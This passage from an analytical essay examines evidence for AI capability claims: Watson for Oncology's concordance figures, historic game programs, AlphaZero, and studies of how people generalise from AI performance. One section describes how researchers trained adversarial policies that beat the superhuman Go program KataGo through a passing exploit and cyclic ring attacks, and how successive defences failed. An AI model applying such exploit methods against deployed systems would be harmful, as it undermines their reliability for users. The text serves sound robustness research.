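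Some of these disagreements had little to do with medical skill, so a low score could make Watson look worse than it was. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) found 66% agreement on lung cancer in China, and estimated that this would rise to 93% if Watson offered two drugs that Chinese doctors commonly used instead of the ones on its list. Elsewhere, some disagreements arose because patients could not afford the recommended drug or their insurance did not cover it.

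A high score could also make Watson look better than it was. Liu and colleagues started with 182 patients but left out 33 because Watson did not support their cases. If we count those as failures, agreement falls from 66% to 54%. The researchers at Manipal excluded four rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on, just as INTERNIST-I's builders had excluded diseases missing from its knowledge base. None of these scores measures the range of cases the program could handle.

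It's also unclear how much of the agreement required a system like Watson. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of programs for tumour boards, includes a lung cancer program that simply applied rules from treatment guidelines. It matched the doctors' choices exactly in 57% of cases and at least partly in 79%, very close to Watson's combined figures of 53% and 82%. The comparison is rough because the patients and cancers were different, but it suggests that a program can reach this level of agreement by following standard guidelines.

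### How 73% became 90%

Manipal's breast cancer study produced the figure that IBM promoted most. In December 2016, IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* reported that Watson had agreed with the hospital's tumour board in 90% of cases. The researchers had first compared Watson's advice with the board's decisions from about two years earlier and found only 73% agreement. The board then reviewed old cases using current science, and agreement rose to 90%. IBM concluded that Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science".

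The full paper, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues' *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, was published in 2018 and gave a final figure of 93% of 638 patients. Several of its authors worked for IBM, and another was Edward Shortliffe, the original developer of MYCIN.

Coiera found a serious flaw in the second comparison. The board had reconsidered only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so the study could not detect whether the board would have changed its mind about cases where they had agreed. The agreement rate could therefore rise or stay the same, but not fall.

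If medicine had not changed in those two years, and the board had a 73% chance of choosing a treatment on Watson's lists each time it considered a patient, the first comparison would give 73% agreement. If the board then reconsidered only the other 27%, it would agree with Watson on 73% of those, or about 20% of all patients. That would bring the total to 93%, the published figure. If the board had reconsidered every case, the result would have been 73% again.

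The board's decisions were surely less random than this, and new treatments probably explain some of the changes. But experts often disagree about treatment, as the reviewers in MYCIN's blinded study did, and a board might well disagree with its own earlier decisions. The rise to 93% is therefore no evidence that Watson had kept up with the science.

Coiera thought that only the first comparison was reliable, and even the 73% included treatments from the orange list. The paper did not say how long that list was, and a list of ten treatments would often include the board's choice. In just 46% of cases, the board's choice matched a treatment that Watson actually recommended.

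Manipal's figure also affects the later meta-analysis. Zhou and colleagues counted 792 agreements among 890 breast cancer patients, 638 of them from Manipal. Even if Watson had matched the doctors on all 252 other patients, it must have matched them on at least 540 of the 638 at Manipal, or 85%. Zhou and colleagues must therefore have used the result from after the re-review. Using the original 73% would lower their overall figure by about 7 percentage points.

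IBM's post also reported only 45% agreement for metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. The post said that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that doctors had often overridden its well-reasoned recommendations because of the patient's circumstances. This may be true, since a patient might reasonably refuse the most effective drug because of its side effects. But IBM was treating agreement as evidence for Watson without treating disagreement as evidence against it.

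### Why agreement is weak evidence

None of these percentages measures whether patients did better. Tupasela and Di Nucci explain the problem with four imaginary scenarios. If Watson and the doctors agree, they may both have chosen the best treatment, in which case Watson has only confirmed what the doctors already thought. Or they may both have chosen a poor one, and their agreement will give everyone false confidence. If they disagree, either Watson or the doctors may be right. In each case, concordance can't show which of the two scenarios occurred.

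Agreement with a hospital's specialists is also an odd measure of a product that IBM hoped would improve care, because a program that always agreed with them would never change a treatment. Vincent The, who worked for a Dutch company helping to introduce Watson, told STAT that he wanted to know whether it would "challenge us in our thinking".

Hospitals could also raise concordance without improving Watson's medical knowledge. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand added local treatments to its version, and its doctors were unimpressed when Watson recommended those treatments back to them. Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences could raise concordance in the same way on a larger scale. Watson's recommendations would match those of doctors who already shared the preferences, whether or not the preferences were correct.

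Watson may have been most useful where there were no specialists to compare it with. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. Its patients may well have received better treatment than generalists would have chosen on their own. But the doctors would have followed close to 100% of the suggestions even if the advice had been bad, so proper evidence would have to come from patient outcomes.

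Somashekhar saw another benefit in Watson because Manipal's tumour board had time to discuss only about one case in six. Zhou and colleagues also cite a Chinese study of colon cancer in which Watson took 7.3 minutes per case on average and the specialists took 15.5. Saving time is useful if the advice is sound, but Coiera pointed out that nobody had measured how Watson's advice affected doctors' decisions, or how any changed decisions affected patients.

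The studies were also hard to compare. Tupasela and Di Nucci note that one team used version 17.1 of the software and another used version 18.9, while many did not report a version. IBM's website did not explain what had changed between versions. The Danish doctors entered 17 facts about each patient, while a Korean team entered 13. Higher agreement in one study than in another could have been due to the software, the amount of information, the patients or the doctors.

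### What IBM said in public and in private

A couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital trained Watson, but STAT's 2017 investigation found that IBM's customers often misunderstood where its advice came from. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that the advice was like "a worldwide consultation". Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the trainers' influence "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that their long experience was the next best thing to randomized trials.

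IBM was less clear about how Watson was trained. One of its sales representatives said that Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, but the system could recommend only what its trainers had taught it. When reporters asked whether training at a single hospital introduced bias, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, said that "the sheer amount of data" removed it. IBM later said that she had been talking about Watson in general. In 2018, another senior executive, John Kelly, said that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results", which is hard to reconcile with the use of synthetic cases in its training.

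The slides that STAT obtained in 2018 were much more critical. Andrew Norden, the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented them to colleagues in June and July 2017. According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", and the number of training cases had been "determined without statistical input". A doctor at the Florida hospital had told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases."

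In the best-known example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer who was bleeding severely. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns doctors not to give it to such patients.

Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this recommendation had come up while IBM was testing the system, and that no real patient had received it. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the slides. The example is therefore evidence of a dangerous fault in the software at the time, but not of an injury. The hospital added that the tool was meant to supplement doctors' judgement. IBM said it had improved the product in response to feedback, issuing 11 software releases in the past year, and that 230 hospitals were using it.

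In his slides, Norden also criticised IBM's concordance research as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden himself co-wrote the Manipal paper, and IBM's two blog posts promoting the concordance results carry the title he held, deputy chief health officer. In one presentation, he warned that a rigorous study would now be "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best", because IBM was already selling the product.

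After leaving IBM in August 2017, Norden defended the decision to sell Watson without a clinical trial. He pointed out that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes, because their value is obvious. But it is obvious because people who jump from a plane without a parachute almost always die. Watson usually recommended treatment that specialists would have chosen anyway, so any benefit to their patients would have been much smaller and hard to detect without a trial.

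### The end of Watson Health

In August 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. Kelly replied that some of the coverage distorted and ignored facts. Two months later, DiSanzo left her post and Kelly took over.

IBM had meanwhile paid $2.6 billion for Truven, which had records on 100 million patients, and about $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, a medical imaging company. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, which renamed it Merative. The sale included databases and imaging software that IBM had acquired by buying other companies and that had little to do with the system that won *Jeopardy!*.

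## What did champion game programs show?

Long before Watson, IBM had promoted Arthur Samuel's checkers program in the 1950s and 1960s and the chess computer Deep Blue in the 1990s by having them play against people. Games suited AI research because they have exact rules, a clear winner and human experts to measure a program against. Chess also had prestige. Korf points out in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that computer chess is older than the name of the field. Claude Shannon published a paper on it in 1950, six years before the Dartmouth conference made "artificial intelligence" the accepted term.

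In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. That was a reasonable inference if playing well required something like human judgement. No computer can examine every way a chess game might continue, so it seemed that a program would have to pick out the few lines that mattered, as a strong player does.

The historian Thomas Haigh gives a less flattering explanation in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*. Mathematicians and programmers tended to be good at chess, so they thought it was a good test of intelligence. By the 1970s, he says, it was clear that the techniques behind stronger chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence. "Nothing" is a bit strong, because programmers have used the same search techniques on many other problems. But the programs were improving mainly by examining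 more positions, which made them no better at anything else. McCarthy later compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if researchers had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a formula called an evaluation function. It learned by storing positions it had already analysed, which in effect let it search further ahead when it looked them up later, and by adjusting the weights in the evaluation function as it played. Samuel wrote the list of features to be weighted, such as how many pieces each side had, so the function was partly hand-built and partly learned.

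The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints Jonathan Schaeffer's account of Samuel's checkers program. Schaeffer led the team behind Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. IBM showed Samuel's program on television in February 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, predicted that a demonstration for shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points, and it did.

The program's famous win came in 1962. The editors of a book on AI wanted Samuel to include the program's best game, so he arranged for it to play Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players", but he did not win the state title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. He had apparently made his reputation by beating local players.

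Schaeffer later checked the game with Chinook. The position was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he gave up the last piece guarding his back row and let the program have a king for free. Nine moves later the program made a serious mistake that should have let Nealey draw. Samuel's published notes describe this move as a masterstroke that made the win certain. Nealey also missed the chance to draw, and afterwards praised the machine for playing "a perfect ending without one misstep".

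The program's later results were much worse. Nealey won a six-game rematch by post with one win and five draws. In 1966, the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Including its earlier win, it had one win, five draws and nine losses. That was a great achievement for a learning program of the time, but nowhere near a champion's record.

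People remembered the win by Samuel's program. Schaeffer quotes a 1979 magazine article saying that computers "became unbeatable in checkers several years ago". In 1992, he asked a member of Canada's science funding council why it had turned down his request for money to study checkers, and the man began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" By then Chinook was good enough to trouble the best player in the world, Marion Tinsley. *CHINOOK The World Man-Machine Checkers Champion* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996) reports a match in which Tinsley won one game and drew thirteen, the closest anyone had come to beating him in over 40 years. Schaeffer's team solved checkers only in 2007, by proving that perfect play leads to a draw.

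IBM now describes the match more carefully, calling Nealey a "self-described" checkers master in *The games that helped AI evolve*. The original overclaim was about checkers itself, before anyone had drawn conclusions about broader intelligence. It rested on a single game, which was too little evidence, and a few more games refuted it.

### How a chess program chooses a move

Deep Blue combined a search through possible moves with an evaluation function. A small example shows how the two work together. Suppose White can choose between a quiet move and an attack, and Black has two sensible replies to each. The program scores the four positions that might result, in units of one pawn, with positive numbers good for White:

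- after the quiet move, +0.10 or +0.30
- after the attack, +0.60 or −0.20

Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so the quiet move is worth +0.10 and the attack −0.20. The program therefore plays the quiet move. Once it has found that the quiet move guarantees +0.10, it can reject the attack as soon as it finds the reply that scores −0.20, without examining the other reply. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program look much further ahead in the same time.

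The scores themselves come from the evaluation function. In its simplest form, this multiplies each feature *f* of the position by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

In the position that scored +0.10, White is a pawn behind but has more active pieces. White also has a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far side of the board and becoming a queen. With some made-up weights, the calculation is:

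| Feature | White's count minus Black's | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material, in pawns | −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Squares the pieces can move to | +8 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
| Passed pawns | +1 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Rooks on open files | +1 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Total | | | +0.10 |

Suppose the rules change so that a pawn reaching the far side becomes a knight instead of a queen. A passed pawn is then worth less, perhaps 0.15, and the position with the passed pawn scores −0.25. If the other three positions have no passed pawns, their scores stay the same, and the attack at −0.20 becomes the better choice. But a program with the old weights would still play the quiet move until someone worked out what a passed pawn is worth under the new rule and changed its weight.

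### What people built into Deep Blue

Deep Blue applied the same principles on a far larger scale. According to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), it had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, and examined 100 to 200 million positions per second. It usually looked about twelve moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and much further in forcing lines such as a series of captures.

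Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, and people had chosen most of the patterns and weights by hand. The team often discovered missing knowledge by watching the machine play. For instance, the chips in an earlier version could not recognise when each side had one bishop and the two moved on squares of opposite colours. Such positions are much more likely to end in a draw. The team added the missing knowledge in software, which slowed the whole system down, and later put far more chess knowledge into the new chips.

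People also supplied knowledge for the beginning and end of the game. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, each with a move to play. A second, larger book drew on 700,000 games by strong players and gave a bonus to moves that grandmasters had often chosen. When five or fewer pieces remained, Deep Blue could look up the result of perfect play in precomputed tables.

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin coached Deep Blue for the 1997 rematch. Murray Campbell, one of its creators, told AI Business that the team doubled the size of the system for that match, made it twice as fast and added a lot more chess knowledge. Because the team made these changes together, the two matches cannot show how much of the improvement came from speed and how much from knowledge.

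Deep Blue won the rematch against Kasparov 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. This was strong evidence that it played at the level of a world champion, but weak evidence that it was better than Kasparov. If two equally good players have three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two.

### Was Deep Blue intelligent?

IBM's website for the match said in its list of frequently asked questions that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf thought this was wrong, because AI researchers had developed Deep Blue's main techniques largely for problems such as chess. He suspected that IBM was avoiding the term because AI had acquired a reputation for broken promises. Since about 1960, researchers had been promising almost continuously that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

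IBM gave some credit to expert systems, citing the opening book. Korf objected that the book was only a table of moves, not a set of rules, and was useful only at the start of the game.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) disagreed with commentators who thought the machine showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly" without understanding the position. McDermott was not easily convinced. Only the year before, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, and two decades earlier he had mocked the name of the General Problem Solver.

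He argues that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into small steps that are not intelligent themselves. Brains presumably work this way too, since no single operation of a neuron shows intelligence. People think a grandmaster's insight is different because they can't observe how it works. A grandmaster might unconsciously compare the position with 10,000 others he has studied until the right one just occurs to him. If a computer made the same comparisons, observers could see every laborious step and would call the process blind.

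McDermott still thought that Deep Blue had very little intelligence because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He called it a "little bit" intelligent, with a tremendous amount of knowledge about an incredibly narrow area. Campbell also acknowledged how narrow it was, saying that if anyone changed the rules even a little, "we have to go back to the drawing board to build a new system".

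McDermott seems right that a program can be intelligent even if it works by searching through positions. But how a program works is useful evidence about what else it can do. Alpha-beta pruning works for any game in which two players take turns and can see the whole board, so Deep Blue's search method could have transferred to checkers, though its 8,000 patterns, opening book and endgame tables could not. An observer who knew this in 1997 could have predicted Campbell's answer about rule changes without testing the machine on another game.

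### Programs that read the rules

Barney Pell, then a student at Cambridge, had made a similar complaint about the whole field in *METAGAME* (1992). He argued that human researchers usually did most of the interesting analysis of a game, so a program's wins were not really evidence that the program, rather than its programmer, was doing anything interesting.

He illustrated this with a thought experiment. A researcher will soon receive the rules of an unknown game and must write a program to play it against experts, with pay depending on the results. If the game happens to be chess, specialists in game programs can tell him to use the latest version of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. For any other game, they can recommend a fast search, but he will also need an evaluation function, and they have little advice on choosing its features. Or they can recommend a program that learns, but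 most such programs learned from skilled opponents, so he would first have to find an expert.

Pell proposed a different kind of tournament, in which programs receive the rules of new games only after their programmers can no longer help. A published program generates the games at random from a known class. Pell preferred this to having people design the games, because researchers would then try to guess what the designers might come up with. The class should include some familiar games, but also so many unfamiliar ones that nobody could analyse them all beforehand.

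*Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) then described a program of this kind, METAGAMER, which played symmetric chess-like games, a class that includes chess, checkers, noughts and crosses, Chinese chess and shogi (Japanese chess). METAGAMER read a game's rules and built an evaluation function from them, including a value for each type of piece. Those values resembled the ones human experts use in known games and were good enough for competitive play the first time it tried a game. In the passed-pawn example, METAGAMER would have worked out its own values after the new rule, so its programmer would not have had to change the weight.

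Pell had given METAGAMER general knowledge about what tends to matter in chess-like games, so its generality was limited, like that of the expert system shell EMYCIN. Unlike EMYCIN, METAGAMER needed no human work to play a new game in its class.

From 2005, researchers at Stanford ran a yearly competition in general game playing. Each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a logical notation and had only minutes to prepare. Some early winners built an evaluation function from the rules. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 with a simpler method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program played many quick games to the end, partly at random, and gradually concentrated on the moves that won most often. The rules define who has won, so this method can work without an evaluation function.

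These competitions produced single programs that could play many kinds of game without help, including games their programmers had never seen. That is generality by the definition used here, but only within games that have formal rules. The programs were much weaker at chess than specialised ones, so the field still had to choose between power and generality, as Newell had described it doing in the 1960s.

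### Does learning remove the problem?

Pell doubted that programs could become good by playing each other. In chess, for example, a program might learn the value of a passed pawn by losing to an opponent that turns one into a queen. But that takes many careful moves, and an opponent that hasn't already learned the pawn's value is unlikely to make them. He thought two such programs would learn nothing from each other, and neither would become even reasonably good at chess.

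DeepMind's AlphaZero showed in 2017 that this was too pessimistic. Starting from the rules and random play, it became stronger than the best existing programs at chess, shogi and Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but it had learned partly from human games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, explain the method for KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in much the same way:

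1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A tree search uses these suggestions and estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. After many games against itself, the network learns to imitate the moves that the search chose and to predict who won.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

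Looking ahead gives the program something to learn from even when its opponent is no better than it is. If a search finds that a pawn can reach the far side of the board, the network can learn that similar pawns are valuable. No one has to list "passed pawn" as a feature or give it a weight.

DeepMind's next system, MuZero, needed even less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero, which used the rules to work out what each move would lead to. MuZero learned to predict the relevant consequences. It played chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari video games.

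In May 2017, Live Science reported that nobody had yet made a general learning system that worked as well as a purpose-built computer. By the end of that year, this was no longer true, at least for board games. A champion program does not always need the kind of hand-written chess knowledge that Deep Blue depended on.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. AI Business describes AlphaZero as a program that "can play chess, Go and Shogi", which is true of the training method. But the network trained on chess could not play Go, and a new game meant starting the training again. Like "GPS" and "Watson", the name "AlphaZero" refers to both a reusable method and the separate systems people made with it.

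The general method was still a big advance on Deep Blue, because mastering a new game took mostly computer time instead of years of work by engineers and grandmasters. People still had to choose how to represent the board and the moves. They also had to provide a simulation in which the program could play millions of games quickly and always find out who had won, and medicine has no equivalent.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

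Learned skill can also have gaps within a single game. Wang and colleagues looked for them by training an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies, but could not see the network's weights.

Their first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules. When KataGo chose moves without searching ahead, the adversary got it to pass too early, which ended the game before KataGo had captured some stray stones in its own territory. Under the computer rules KataGo was set to use, territory containing those stones didn't count for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used for KataGo. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead, so these wins reveal little about KataGo's skill. Wang and colleagues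 then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the corrected program, and this one exposed a genuine weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds it. A person could easily defend the ring, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before the whole group is captured, often until one move before.

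This cyclic attack won over 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than any human in normal play. Searching further helped only a little. The attack still won 36 of 50 games (72%) when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour even on a good home computer. By Wilson's formula, the true rate was probably between 58% and 83%.

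The adversary beats KataGo but is not a better Go player, since human amateurs beat it easily. KataGo in turn beats professionals, who would easily beat the adversary. Rankings based on ordinary games cannot represent a circle like this, because they rest on the assumption that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat weaker ones.

The weak spot that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo was simple enough for a person to exploit. An expert Go player on their team learned the attack from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional could beat practically anyone. One possible objection is that any fixed opponent would lose to a machine that could practise against it for long enough, while a human champion would notice the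 trick after a few defeats and adjust. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that KataGo was bound to have some weak spots, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but that doesn't explain why this one was so simple.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Other people used the attack against several leading ones, including Leela Zero and FineArt. In a separate study, researchers won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero by exploiting it with a moderate amount of search. The adversary trained on KataGo did much worse when it played other programs directly, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A person who understood the attack could adapt it to a new opponent better than the adversary could.

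### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the updated program with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further, along with two others. One trained KataGo against a series of adversaries by repeating a cycle of attack and defence nine times. The other replaced the type of neural network that Go programs normally use with a vision transformer, which analyses an image or board in patches. The table gives some of the results for the versions of KataGo, with further figures from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

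| Defending program | Positions examined per move | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice positions | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | New cyclic | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | New cyclic | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | Larger cyclic | 56% |
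| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | Final adversary of the series | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | Separately trained cyclic | 81% |

The rows involve different attackers, so the rise from 27% to 56% means that the researchers found a better attack, not that KataGo got worse between December 2023 and May 2024. Each defence worked against the attacks it had been trained on and failed against new ones. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the earlier adversaries, but the separately trained one beat it after using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender.

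A human player would see these attacks as small variations on one idea. They differ in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, and none is much harder to defend against than the others. KataGo evidently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning that ring-shaped groups in general can be in danger.

The researchers also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, then cannot capture one in return because a rule against repeating positions forbids it. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched further. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network received a signal marking the moves the rule forbade.

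Changing the type of network did not help either. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the version with a vision transformer was almost superhuman but still lost to the original cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause. A program that practises only against itself may settle into habits that neither side exploits. This explanation is tentative because they reached it largely by ruling out the network design.

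If they are right, Pell's argument about ignorant opponents partly holds. AlphaZero disproved it for passed pawns, because they come up constantly and a search can determine their value. Large rings of stones, however, are rare in normal Go games, and if neither copy of the program can attack one, neither will learn to defend it.

Public use did not reveal the weakness, although many professionals had practised with KataGo since its release in 2019. They were trying to play good Go, and the cyclic attack works against KataGo despite being poor play. More matches against strong players would therefore have been a poor way to find it.

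Ordinary matches still show how strong the program is. In July 2026, South Korea's Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, winning the last game by 11.5 points (Kang, 2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026). Shin still lost the first game. The headline of Kang's report in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* credited him with going beyond AI, but a win that depends on a head start is not evidence that people have caught up.

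The following month, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported another way to win, described by Ke Jie, a champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. He said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid and playing chaotic moves, even when they gave the program nine stones. He was sure he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick. Nobody can test that against the 2017 version of AlphaGo. His remark is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it fits the experimental results.

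## Why do people read broad ability into a narrow success?

KataGo's weakness was surprising because no human who can beat professionals would lose a ring of stones that an amateur could save. Among people, one skill is good evidence of others. A doctor who can choose the right drugs for a rare form of meningitis can usually also hold a conversation, read a chart and notice that a patient is dying. Examiners don't need to test all of these abilities, because nobody becomes such a doctor without growing up among people and spending years on hospital wards. MYCIN had rules but none of this experience, so it could match specialists on meningitis and still recommend only an antibiotic for a cholera patient.

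### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguishes a system's performance, which is what it does on a particular task, from its competence, which is the wider ability we would expect of a person who did the same task. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) uses chess as an example. Programs on ordinary laptops played better than any human, but they could not explain why a type of move was good, and they could teach a person only by playing against them.

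He gave more everyday examples in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). A stranger who gives you sensible directions can probably also tell you how to pay on the bus. Someone who says a photo shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption but not answer any questions.

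Current models can both caption the photo and answer the questions. Brooks was right that writing the caption was no evidence that a system could do the rest. But his distinction is only a reason to check for the wider competence, and doesn't show that a particular system lacks it.

Exams written for people raise the same problem. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell points out that they rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet. The same bar exam mark may therefore predict much less about a language model than about a law graduate.

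### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these inferences directly. They asked people recruited online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

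For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers trained a program to predict when they would, and it predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. So people don't generally take one correct answer as proof of broad ability. They generalise as they would about a person, for instance from chemistry to metabolism, and go wrong when the model's abilities aren't related in the same way. Llama-2 70B, for example, solved a calculation in economics but failed at basic arithmetic.

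A better model can therefore give its user worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets every answer right. After seeing the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, the user may give it all three subjects, and if each has the same number of questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

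To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared people's predicted beliefs with the answers of eight models. If *b* is the believed probability that an answer is right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for each question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *α* is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. Relying on the model is worthwhile if *b* is greater than *α*(1 − *b*), which means *b* must be above *α*/(1 + *α*). That threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The researchers then divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached.

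GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at 99% (0.379), and Vafa and colleagues concluded that people can become overconfident in the most capable models. But the top score at 99% was only 0.392, for a small model called Alpaca. When *α* is that large, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trusted wrong answers. The figures imply an average belief of roughly 62% for GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% for Alpaca's. Dividing by the highest possible total also means that GPT-4 got no credit for making fewer mistakes. The imaginary example shows that the effect is possible, but these results are weak evidence that it was large.

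*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared beliefs about machines with beliefs about people. Its 203 participants answered trivia questions in sets of 12 and estimated how well another person or an AI system, matched for accuracy, had done. Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 points on average, and the other person to beat it by 0.8. Those who saw the real scores after every set still expected the AI's results in art history, video games, cities and maths to correlate more closely than a person's, although the actual pattern was nearly the same for both. This is the most direct evidence that people expect a machine's ability to be more general than a person's.

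People also assume that what is hard for humans is hard for machines. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right, but did no better on the problems that people find easy than on the ones they find hard. Participants expected it to do worse on the hard ones, though difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it did when they were predicting a person's results. A success on a hard problem also raised their opinion of ChatGPT more than a success on an easy one.

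In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants repeatedly choose whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI. People got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both. If half the problems are easy, using the AI for everything gives 66% correct answers, but using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones gives 72%. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain "black box".

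Later results are more mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a diagram-drawing tool that failed either on simple diagrams or on complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error in ten and 21 cents after seeing five in ten. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, and that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people can accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if it is easy to see, as it was here.

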